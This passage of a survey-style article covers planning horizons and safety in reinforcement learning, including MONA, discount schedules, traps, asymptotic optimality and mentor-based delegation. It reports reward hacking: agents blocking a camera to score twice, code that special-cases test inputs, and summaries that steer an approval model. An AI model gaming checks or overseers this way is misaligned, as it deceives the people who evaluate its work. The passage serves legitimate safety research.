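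The third environment is a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated final rates from the original data and added a small experiment in which the agent got its approval from a trained classifier instead of a perfect overseer.

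| | Blocks the camera to score twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes its poor performance to too little training.

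Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and found that a longer one made the agent more likely to complete the task but also to find the camera trick. When approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though even with large errors some horizons gave good results without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. In practice, a designer won't know how many steps the shortest undesirable plan takes, so they have to set the horizon conservatively.

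Looking slightly further ahead can also make the result worse, as in the earlier example with three options. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Traps that the overseer misses

A MONA agent doesn't avoid a trap that its overseer fails to foresee. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 1.1 with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a permanent trap, an agent that knows the risk and is patient enough takes the safe reward. A MONA agent takes the higher reward unless the overseer's approval for the risky action is at least 0.1 lower than for the safe one. An overseer who doesn't know about the risk has no reason to give the risky action a lower approval, and the agent then has a 63% chance of being trapped within 1,000 steps.

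One reply is that a long horizon wouldn't help with a trap that neither the agent nor the overseer knows about. The objection is stronger when the agent understands the danger better than its overseer, since a MONA agent has no reason to act on that knowledge. The agent could explain the danger to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest having agents explain their actions before receiving approval, but they warn that this makes it easier for an agent to win approval by being persuasive.

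The overseer can't solve this by waiting to see which actions turn out well and then approving them. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a separate model that was not being trained. The agent soon learned to write summaries that steered this model, and nationality affected the decisions again. The follow-up post *MONA three month later* adds that a highly accurate predictor of outcomes would cause the same problem. Approval has to depend on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, so a MONA agent's foresight about traps is generally limited to what its overseer can understand.

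MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which Farquhar and colleagues say might severely restrict a highly capable agent.

### The cost of impatience

Developers who want the most capable system have a reason to choose longer horizons. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less reward than an ordinary one. They give the example of a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought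 people could still detect and correct.

They reply that a higher measured reward doesn't always mean a better result. In the programming task, the ordinary agent scored higher but wrote worse code. But a developer who looks only at the score won't see this advantage of MONA, so competition could favour long horizons even where they make the product worse.

To limit the drawbacks another way, Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, train agents that remain patient but have no preference between courses of events of different lengths. These agents do as well as they can within each possible length, but choose among the lengths at random. Thorstad objects that this can waste a great deal, and the possible loss has no upper limit. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100.

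Regulation could reduce the competitive pressure. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Regulators would have to identify these agents to enforce the rule, but an agent's training doesn't directly reveal how far ahead it plans.

### Short training and long goals

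An agent trained on ten-minute episodes won't necessarily care only about the next ten minutes. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of episode, which can have different lengths. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises the agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

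In Carlsmith's test case, an agent chooses each day between a reward of 1 for itself and a reward of 10 for the next day's agent. If each day is an episode and training is really confined to it, the agent should learn to take the 1. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), agents trained with a simple policy gradient method, which directly reinforces actions that led to reward, took the 1. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, gave up their own reward almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes. An agent that often cooperates in this way also often receives 10 from the day before, and the algorithm can wrongly credit that reward to the agent's cooperation that day.

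Training can extend the horizon in other ways too. If developers train many agents over 100 games and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for it. Language models predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Carlsmith notes that training also encourages computations that help with later tokens. Producing text this way therefore doesn't show that they are myopic.

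Even when the incentivized episode is short, the agent's goal might extend beyond it. An agent trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. Both goals can earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected for consequences a trillion years away, yet some people care about them.

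Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but can't guarantee that the agent won't do it for other reasons. It can still undo some existing behaviours. When they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training replaced it with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning from scratch. This result applies to behaviour that training can observe and correct, so it doesn't cover a goal that affects behaviour only after training.

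### How far ahead current agents are trained to look

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate individual responses and the model learns to produce ones that get higher ratings. *MONA three month later* describes this as already close to MONA, since training optimises one response at a time and any foresight comes from the raters. But agents that write and test software or operate a computer have to take many actions before anyone can judge the result, and when training rewards that final result, the episode is the whole task.

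Developers publish little about the episode lengths and discount factors they use for commercial agents. Farquhar and colleagues give the prompts and rewards for their Gemini experiments but withhold parts of the training procedure as proprietary. Their language-model episodes have only two steps, yet ordinary training produced cheating in both tasks.

A published discount factor would reveal little without the episode length. Heath uses γ = 1 in the camera task, which would give the agent an unlimited planning horizon if the task never ended. But each episode stops after at most 50 steps, so the agent's horizon is no longer than that. Similarly, training on undiscounted tasks that last a working day encourages an agent to care about the rest of the day, including whether somebody interrupts it, but doesn't directly reward plans for the following week.

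An agent trained this way might still make such plans if it has learned a goal that extends beyond the task. It might also plan over a shorter horizon than the one its training rewards, because long plans are hard to learn. Carlsmith recommends studying the details of a training process to find out which horizon it rewards, and running experiments. The button and the daily choice are simple experiments of this kind, since both let an agent accept a loss in one episode for a gain in another. However, a capable agent could recognise the test, and if it had long-range goals, it would then have a reason to press the button.

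## The view that the horizon should grow with the agent's age

Most of the methods described so far fix the planning horizon before the agent starts. But in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the best horizon rose with the amount of data, and an agent usually has more data the longer it runs. Some theorists therefore let the horizon grow with the agent's age. The agent plans only a short way ahead at first and much further later, so there is no fixed number of steps beyond which it ignores disasters.

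### Weights tied to the calendar

Suppose each step t, counted from the start of the agent's life, has its own weight γ_t. Step 5,000 then has the same weight whether the agent thinks about it at age 10 or at age 4,999. Let Γ_t be the total weight that remains at age t, which is γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + … . The value of a stream of rewards from step t onwards is

(γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …) / Γ_t.

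Dividing by Γ_t doesn't affect any choice. It keeps values between 0 and 1, so they can be compared across ages. Ordinary discounting is the special case γ_t = γ^t.

With these weights, an agent becomes more patient without ever abandoning its earlier plans. When it chooses between a reward at one step and a larger reward at a later step, only the ratio of the two weights matters. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at each age are a constant multiple of those it started with. If a ratio changed as the agent aged, the agent would rank some pair of rewards one way now and the other way later.

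With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), where t is the agent's age, step 110 counts 1.19 times as much as step 120. The agent therefore plans to pass up a reward at step 110 for one at step 120 if the later reward is more than 19% larger, and it still prefers to wait when step 110 arrives. If the formula uses the delay instead, so that the present step always counts as step 1, the agent makes the same plan at age 1. But at step 110, an immediate reward counts 66 times as much as one ten steps later, so the agent drops its plan to wait unless the later reward is more than 66 times as large. Many people similarly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have the $100 at once.

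A planning window that moves forward with the agent is an extreme case. With a two-step window, step 3 has no weight at age 1 and full weight at age 2, which is why the agent in the waiting game never collected its reward.

With calendar weights, the agent's later patience is part of its plan from the beginning. At age 1, it gives step 1 about 5,000 times the weight of step 101, but gives step 10,000 only 2% more weight than step 10,100. If it meets the waiting game at step 1, it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately. If it meets the same game at step 10,000, it waits 69 steps and takes 70/71, as it would have planned at age 1.

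### Three schedules

The effective horizon at age t is the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t ≤ ε. How it changes with age depends on the weights.

With γ_t = γ^t, the ratio is γ^h at every age, so the horizon is constant.

With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1). When these are added up, everything cancels except the first term, so Γ_t = 1/t. The ratio is then t/(t+h), and setting it equal to ε gives

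h = t(1/ε − 1).

The horizon is proportional to age. At ε = 0.05, it is always 19 times as long as the agent has lived.

The third schedule is γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t. Replacing the sum with an integral gives Γ_t ≈ 2e^(−√t). The ratio is then e^(√t − √(t+h)), which equals ε when √(t+h) = √t + ln(1/ε). Squaring both sides gives

h = 2√t × ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))².

This horizon grows without limit, but more slowly than age. (Published versions of the formula sometimes omit the factor 2.)

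| Age | γ_t = 0.99^t | γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t | γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 298 | 69 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 298 | 608 | 190,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 298 | 6,000 | 19,000,000 |

### Caution at different ages

In the earlier calculations, where the safe reward was 1 per step, an agent with H = 1/(1 − γ) accepted permanent ruin for any single reward above H. With calendar weights, the threshold is Γ_t/γ_t instead. This is t + 1 for the schedule 1/(t(t+1)) and about 2√t for e^(−√t)/√t. Under the first schedule, an agent will accept permanent ruin for a reward of 12 at age 10, but at age 10,000 it will refuse any reward below 10,001.

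The acceptable risk of a permanent trap falls in the same way. For a 10% raise, an agent with the faster schedule accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10t at age t. If it is offered exactly that risk at every step, its chance of being trapped is 63% after 10,000 steps and 76% after a million. The earlier agent with a constant H of 1,000 also reached 63% after 10,000 steps, but it is almost certain to be trapped after a million. The growing horizon makes risk accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop it, because the sum 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/30 + … has no upper limit. With the slower schedule, the largest acceptable risk is about 1 in 20√t, and the agent is almost certain to be trapped by step 10,000.

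A growing horizon therefore makes an agent least careful when it is youngest and knows least about its environment. A designer can correct this by setting the agent's starting age to 10,000 instead of 1, but then has to justify choosing that number.

By contrast, an agent with a known end date has a horizon that shrinks with age. If every step up to step m counts equally and nothing counts afterwards, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the effective horizon at age t as (m − t + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the horizon falls from 9,500 steps at the start to 95 when 100 steps remain. The agent's caution disappears as the horizon shrinks. With 100 steps left, it accepts ruin for a one-time reward of 101, and at the last step it accepts certain ruin for a 10% higher reward. Ruin at that point matters a great deal if the agent leaves behind a broken machine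 that others still need, but not if it affects only the agent's own later rewards, since there won't be any.

A designer who doesn't know the end date could restart the agent with a doubled horizon whenever the current one runs out. The designer could instead treat the agent's lifetime as uncertain, which can also make the horizon grow.

### Long-run averages

One argument for a growing horizon is that it brings discounted value closer to average reward, which is often what the designer cares about. Suppose rewards alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The average is 1/2, but the discounted value at γ = 0.9 alternates between 0.526 and 0.474, depending on which reward comes next. As the horizon grows, the next reward matters less and the value approaches 1/2.

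Hutter's 2006 comparison of the two criteria generalises this. If the average reward over the agent's life so far and the discounted value of its future both approach limits, the limits are equal. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does, and the converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. Only growth in proportion to age gives both guarantees, which seems to favour the schedule 1/(t(t+1)).

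A growing horizon can also help an agent overcome unfounded fears. A Bayesian agent might start almost certain that any departure from a particular routine leads to a permanent loss of reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls this a dogmatic prior and shows that the agent may never test its belief as long as the routine yields some reward. But if the agent considers only finite environments in which every state remains reachable whatever it does, exploring to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps take up a vanishing share of it, and the agent eventually learns to act optimally, whereas an agent with a bounded horizon can stay in the routine forever.

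This argument holds only if the agent rules out traps from the start. If the agent considers traps possible, its fear of leaving the routine could be justified, and a longer horizon gives the suspected trap more weight in its decisions.

### Recovering from mistakes

Theorists use asymptotic optimality to prove results about learning in more general environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value still attainable from wherever it has ended up. It must do this in every environment of some large class, without knowing in advance which one it is in.

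In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that an agent based on Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that its expected shortfall from the best attainable value goes to zero. The agent assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. It draws one environment according to these probabilities, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were real, updates the probabilities and draws again. If the agent receives less reward than it would expect in that environment, it lowers the environment's probability. The proof does not restrict how fast the horizon grows.

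Asymptotic optimality does not account for mistakes the agent has already made. To derive low regret from it, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. The definition compares an agent that acts optimally from the start with one that follows some other policy, however bad, until step t and then acts optimally. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards goes to zero as t grows.

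If the environment is recoverable and the horizon grows more slowly than age, every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. (The weights must also be positive and never increase.) The agent does almost as well as possible from where it is, and by recoverability that is almost as well as it could have done from anywhere. It remains to translate discounted values into plain sums of reward. If the discounted shortfall stays below ε from step t₀ onwards, the regret after m steps is at most

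t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)] × H_m,

where H_m is the effective horizon at step m. The last term covers rewards that the agent gives up shortly before step m for the sake of later ones. For ε = 0.05 and m = 1,000,000, it is about 6,600 with the schedule e^(−√t)/√t, or 0.7% of the steps. With 1/(t(t+1)) it is about 21 million, and the bound is useless.

A constant horizon also grows more slowly than age, so it meets this condition. But recoverability is then a much stronger requirement on the environment. The table shows how much of its remaining value an agent loses in a quasi-trap that takes away all reward for 1,000 steps.

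| Age at the mistake | γ_t = 0.99^t | γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t | γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99.996% | 99.2% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.996% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 99.996% | 4.9% | 0.001% |

With a constant horizon, the loss never shrinks, so the environment would be recoverable only if escape kept getting faster, which happens in few environments. Leike and colleagues note that if the horizon grows without limit, every finite environment is recoverable as long as some policy leads from each state to every other.

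A growing horizon therefore makes quasi-traps harmless in the long run, but it doesn't help with true traps. In Heaven or Hell, the difference between the two agents stays at 1 under every schedule. Quasi-traps can also take a very long time to become harmless. With the slower schedule, an agent that is a million steps old still loses more than a third of its remaining value to a 1,000-step mistake.

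### How fast is too fast

Growth in proportion to age looked best for matching the average reward, but it makes learning harder. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study a weak form of asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall over its life goes to zero. The agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. They prove that with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), no policy achieves even this in all computable deterministic environments. (An environment is computable if a computer program could simulate it.)

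The proof uses two environments in which the agent chooses between "up" and "down" at every step. In one, up gives 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose the agent repeatedly makes long runs of down, each from some step t to step 2t. By step 2t, the run has taken up half of the agent's life and lowered the average of its values by at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many of these runs. Let T be a step after the last one.

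The other environment is identical, except that after step T, choosing down at every step from any step t to step 2t makes every later use of down give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers this reward. Starting a run at step t would give it 1/4 for half of its remaining weight and 1 for the other half, for a total value of 5/8. The agent actually gets at most 1/2, so it falls short by at least 1/8 at every step after T.

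The agent can't succeed, for two reasons. Its horizon is so long that a reward is still worth having even if unlocking it takes a run of actions as long as the agent's life, and looking for such rewards would take up a fixed share of that life. With a constant horizon, a reward that takes much longer than the horizon to unlock is worth almost nothing, so the agent can ignore it.

For constant γ, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that succeeds. It keeps a list of the environments it considers possible and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At each step t, it also has a 1 in t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up about 95 of the first million steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, and at some point one happens to contain the right sequence of actions.

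The theorem shows that the goal is attainable in principle, but reaching it would take far too long in practice. At γ = 0.99, the bursts don't reach 298 steps until about step 10^129. With two actions, a random burst of 300 steps has about a 1 in 10^90 chance of matching a given sequence.

Later work raised the boundary to growth in proportion to age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports two results by Lattimore. Unless the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments. If it does grow more slowly, an agent called BayesExp, which explores in phases chosen to yield the most information, is weakly optimal even in environments that involve chance. The schedule e^(−√t)/√t meets the conditions for this result and for sublinear regret in recoverable environments. It is the best-supported of the three schedules,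 although neither guarantee limits how long the agent may take to perform well.

None of these agents could be built as described. For any deterministic policy that a computer could run, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action the policy doesn't take and 0 for the one it does. In that environment the policy gets no reward, and almost any other policy would do better. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment has to be about as complex as the agent and built to defeat it, which the world generally isn't.

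### Randomised exploration

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to go to zero with probability 1, so the agent must eventually stop making serious mistakes, even rare ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount schedule, no agent can achieve this in every computable deterministic environment. The argument is much the same. When up gives 1/2 and down gives 0, the agent's value at the start of a run of down that covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight is at most 3/8. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs, and it then misses any reward that can only be reached through one.

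Eight years later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented Inq, short for "inquisitive", in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq achieves the strong form in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. This is compatible with the 2011 theorem because that theorem covers only deterministic policies, and Inq explores at random.

Randomness helps because an agent's value is an average over what it might do next. If a deterministic agent is about to explore for a long time, its value is already low when it starts. A randomised agent with only a tiny chance of exploring for that long has almost the best possible value at the same moment, even if it then happens to explore. Thompson sampling doesn't have this advantage because, after drawing an environment, it commits to one plan for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues give an example in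 which its value drops by a fixed amount infinitely often.

Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and decides again at each step whether to take the next step of one, rather than committing to a whole expedition. For an expedition of m steps, the probability of taking the next step is the smaller of 1/(m²(m+1)) and a constant times the amount the agent expects to learn from the whole expedition. For a ten-step expedition, this probability is at most 1 in 1,100.

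Exploration must depend on how much the agent expects to learn. An agent that instead explored with probability 1/t at each step t would explore infinitely often, but it would explore on two consecutive steps only finitely many times, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. It would miss anything that takes two steps to discover. Inq's exploration fades only when it has little left to learn. Its starting beliefs leave it a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. By then, it can predict the results of any actions over any fixed number of steps.

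The theorem requires a bounded horizon because the agent's predictions are only guaranteed to become accurate over "any fixed number" of time steps. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent needs accurate predictions over ever longer periods, and its horizon might grow faster than its knowledge. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues left open whether Inq or any other agent could be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon, and tentatively suspected that none could. The strongest guarantee had therefore been proved for a constant γ but not for the growing horizons that make quasi-traps recoverable.

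They also tested a simplified Inq in grid worlds where the agent had to find a dispenser that gives a reward on 75% of visits. In a 10 × 10 grid, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. In a 20 × 20 grid, it did better than Thompson sampling. The simplified agents planned only six steps ahead. When the Thompson agent sampled a dispenser location more than six steps away, it moved at random, whereas Inq still had a reason to visit new squares.

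### Optimal inside a trap

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it can still do from where it is, so an agent in Hell counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure.

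Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this remark into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed procedure for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. They call an advanced agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because such an agent has lost most of its power to act.

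The proof starts by showing that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it jumps off a cliff only three times, although it keeps coming back to the edge. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the highest possible reward forever after the fourth jump. The agent can't rule this environment out, and in that environment it would fall short of optimal by a fixed amount every time it stood at the edge and didn't jump. That contradicts strong optimality, so the agent must keep jumping for as long as it can.

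If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts, at most 0.005% after 10,000, and zero over unlimited attempts. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He never tried, so he could never be sure whether he was missing something wonderful.

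The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. Otherwise the agent might have nothing better to look for. The highest reward can still occur infinitely often under this assumption, but it can't fill almost all of the agent's effective horizon.

The proof works for every discount schedule, so the result also covers agents whose horizon grows with age. The schedule affects only whether the theorem's assumption holds, and a growing horizon makes the theorem apply more widely. Suppose rewards alternate between 1 and 0 in blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4 steps and so on. An agent with γ = 0.99 comes arbitrarily close to the maximum value at the start of long blocks of reward 1, so this environment counts as a heaven for it and the assumption fails. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent's horizon spans many blocks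 and its value settles near 1/2, so the assumption holds.

A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. It requires the dangerous situation to come up in a positive share of all steps. The theorem covers Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, even if there is a heaven. The paper counts Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, though Leike and colleagues had left that open.

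The result doesn't show how soon the agent comes to harm. It also depends on what "incapacitated" means in a particular case. The researchers concede that a chess program that cannot destroy itself isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense, so for a small, well-protected system the outcome the theorem describes may be harmless. The theorem applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, so an agent that is allowed to dismiss the possibility that the fourth jump leads to paradise doesn't need to try it.

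To dismiss such ideas safely, the agent needs knowledge that it can't get by experimenting. A Bayesian agent that stops exploring because of its prior isn't asymptotically optimal, but the three researchers consider its behaviour reasonable given their theorem. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor.

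## The view that safety must come from outside help

The approaches described so far try to make a learner safer by changing how far ahead it plans. No discount factor helps in Heaven or Hell, where one of two unlabelled actions is fatal and the learner can't safely find out which. Some researchers conclude that a learner has to get such facts from someone who already knows them. They treat the horizon as given by the task and adjust how sure the agent must be before it acts without asking a mentor.

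### Delegating doubtful actions

Kosoy calls one version of this idea delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to a mentor. When it delegates, it sees the mentor's action and the result.

The agent knows the reward of every state and starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and also how the mentor behaves, as a probability for every action in every state. The agent then repeats this procedure:

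1. Draw a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and for T steps follow the policy that would be best if it were true.
2. Before each action, check it against every hypothesis still on the list. If all of them give the mentor some chance of taking that action in the present state, take it. Otherwise delegate.
3. After each step, update the probabilities using the new state and, if the agent delegated, the mentor's choice.
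4. Remove every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis drawn for the current interval, take any action that passes the check until the interval ends, or delegate if there is none.

The check works because Kosoy's mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The mentor must also take a Blackwell-optimal action with probability above some ε in every state. Both conditions must hold under every hypothesis on the list, and γ must exceed each one's Blackwell threshold.

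In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to delegate to the mentor only once. If the agent draws the hypothesis that action b is fatal, it wants to take action a. Under the other hypothesis, action a is fatal and the mentor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes action a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent takes action a by itself from then on.

The mentor's behaviour is often less conclusive. Suppose a is certainly safe, while b is either better than a or fatal. If b is better, the mentor takes each action half the time, and if b is fatal, the mentor always takes a. An agent that wants to try b has to delegate. If the mentor takes b once, the agent knows that b is safe. If the mentor takes a four times in a row, the probability that b is safe falls from 50% to 5.9%, and after seven times it is 0.8%. With a threshold of η = 0.1, the agent gives up on b after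 four such delegations, and with η = 0.01, after seven. If b is in fact safe, the chance that the agent gives it up is 1 in 16 with η = 0.1 and 1 in 128 with η = 0.01.

Removing a hypothesis can also be dangerous. If a run of unusual events makes the true hypothesis look improbable and the agent removes it, a fatal action may appear safe under every remaining hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the probability of removing the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), since the agent makes at most N − 1 removals and each has a probability of at most η of removing the true one. Kosoy describes removal as letting the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could force the agent to delegate the same action repeatedly.

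### What a longer horizon buys

Kosoy proves a bound on the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses and scaled so that losing all reward counts as 1:

C × [ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N × (1/ε + A) / η²].

Here A is the number of actions, t is roughly how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose from a non-fatal mistake, and C is an unspecified constant. The loss ηN comes from the risk of removing the true hypothesis. The agent loses t/T by ending intervals in poor positions, and this loss is smaller when the intervals are long. The square-root term is the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning. The remaining loss comes from delegation, since a mentor who avoids traps may still act inefficiently.

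A smaller η reduces the risk of discarding the true hypothesis but increases the losses from learning and delegation. Kosoy balances the two by making η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so the agent has to know its horizon in advance. Every term in the bound then shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4).

The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Each one gives the agent a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true, roughly proportional to ηε, and there is only ln N to learn in total. In the table, H stands for 1/(1 − γ) and all other factors are set to 1.

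| H | η | T | Delegations | Share of reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Making the horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the loss to a tenth but requires ten times as many delegations. The share of steps delegated still falls, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. An agent with a good mentor therefore benefits from a longer horizon, unlike an unaided learner in Heaven or Hell.

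The number of hypotheses makes the picture much worse. For a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true, the bound on regret includes a factor of N^(3/2). With the remaining factors still set to 1, it takes these values:

| H | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.28 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 0.09 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 10⁸ | 0.03 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 10¹² | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The agent can't lose more than all its reward, so a bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing. With ten hypotheses, the bound stays at 1 or more until the horizon passes a million steps. Ten is very few, since an agent that is unsure about ten independent yes-or-no questions needs 1,024 hypotheses. With that many, the bound guarantees nothing for horizons up to about 10^18 steps.

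The omitted factors raise these figures. With two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and C = 1, ten hypotheses require about 276 million steps instead of a million. If the mentor takes the best action once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, that horizon becomes about 80 times longer. A designer who needs only a good average over the ten hypotheses can use a much shorter horizon, because the factor is then N^(1/2). If the other factors are 1, this gives a non-empty bound from 100 steps onwards. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions. The scaling with γ is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

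### Asking about unfamiliar situations

A short list of hypotheses may suit a small environment, but a car never encounters exactly the same scene twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead lets the agent judge how similar its situation is to earlier ones.

They measure safety by the chance of getting through a whole run without a catastrophe. Let μ₁ be the probability that step 1 passes safely, μ₂ the same probability for step 2 if step 1 passed safely, and so on. The chance of surviving T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

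Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total extra risk over the run to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, because a small average risk isn't enough with this measure. A risk of 1/√T per step also approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10^44.

The agent never sees how likely a catastrophe was, because in practice people observe only whether one happened. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do. To use the mentor's answer in other situations, it needs an assumption called local generalisation. Each situation is represented as a point with n coordinates. The assumption is that if the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance d, its risk differs from the mentor's by at most L × d, for some constant L.

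Plaut and colleagues illustrate this assumption with spots on an X-ray. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot is probably also right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. But if cancer risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail when spots were described only by size, and the agent would need a description that places the two cases far apart.

Local generalisation alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. They divide the situations into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It must guess in at least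 nine out of ten sections. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is less than 1 in 50,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the rule might be "brake when the distance is below some threshold", with only the threshold unknown. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure simplicity with standard quantities from learning theory, and for some classes they also assume that the situations are not concentrated on a few points. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate rules and uses them to propose an action. It asks the mentor on randomly chosen steps and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from every stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.

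### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful. Plaut and colleagues extended the method to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Their proof uses three reductions to turn an ordinary learning algorithm into an agent that can do this. The figures below assume a million steps and situations with one coordinate, and they omit constants and logarithms.

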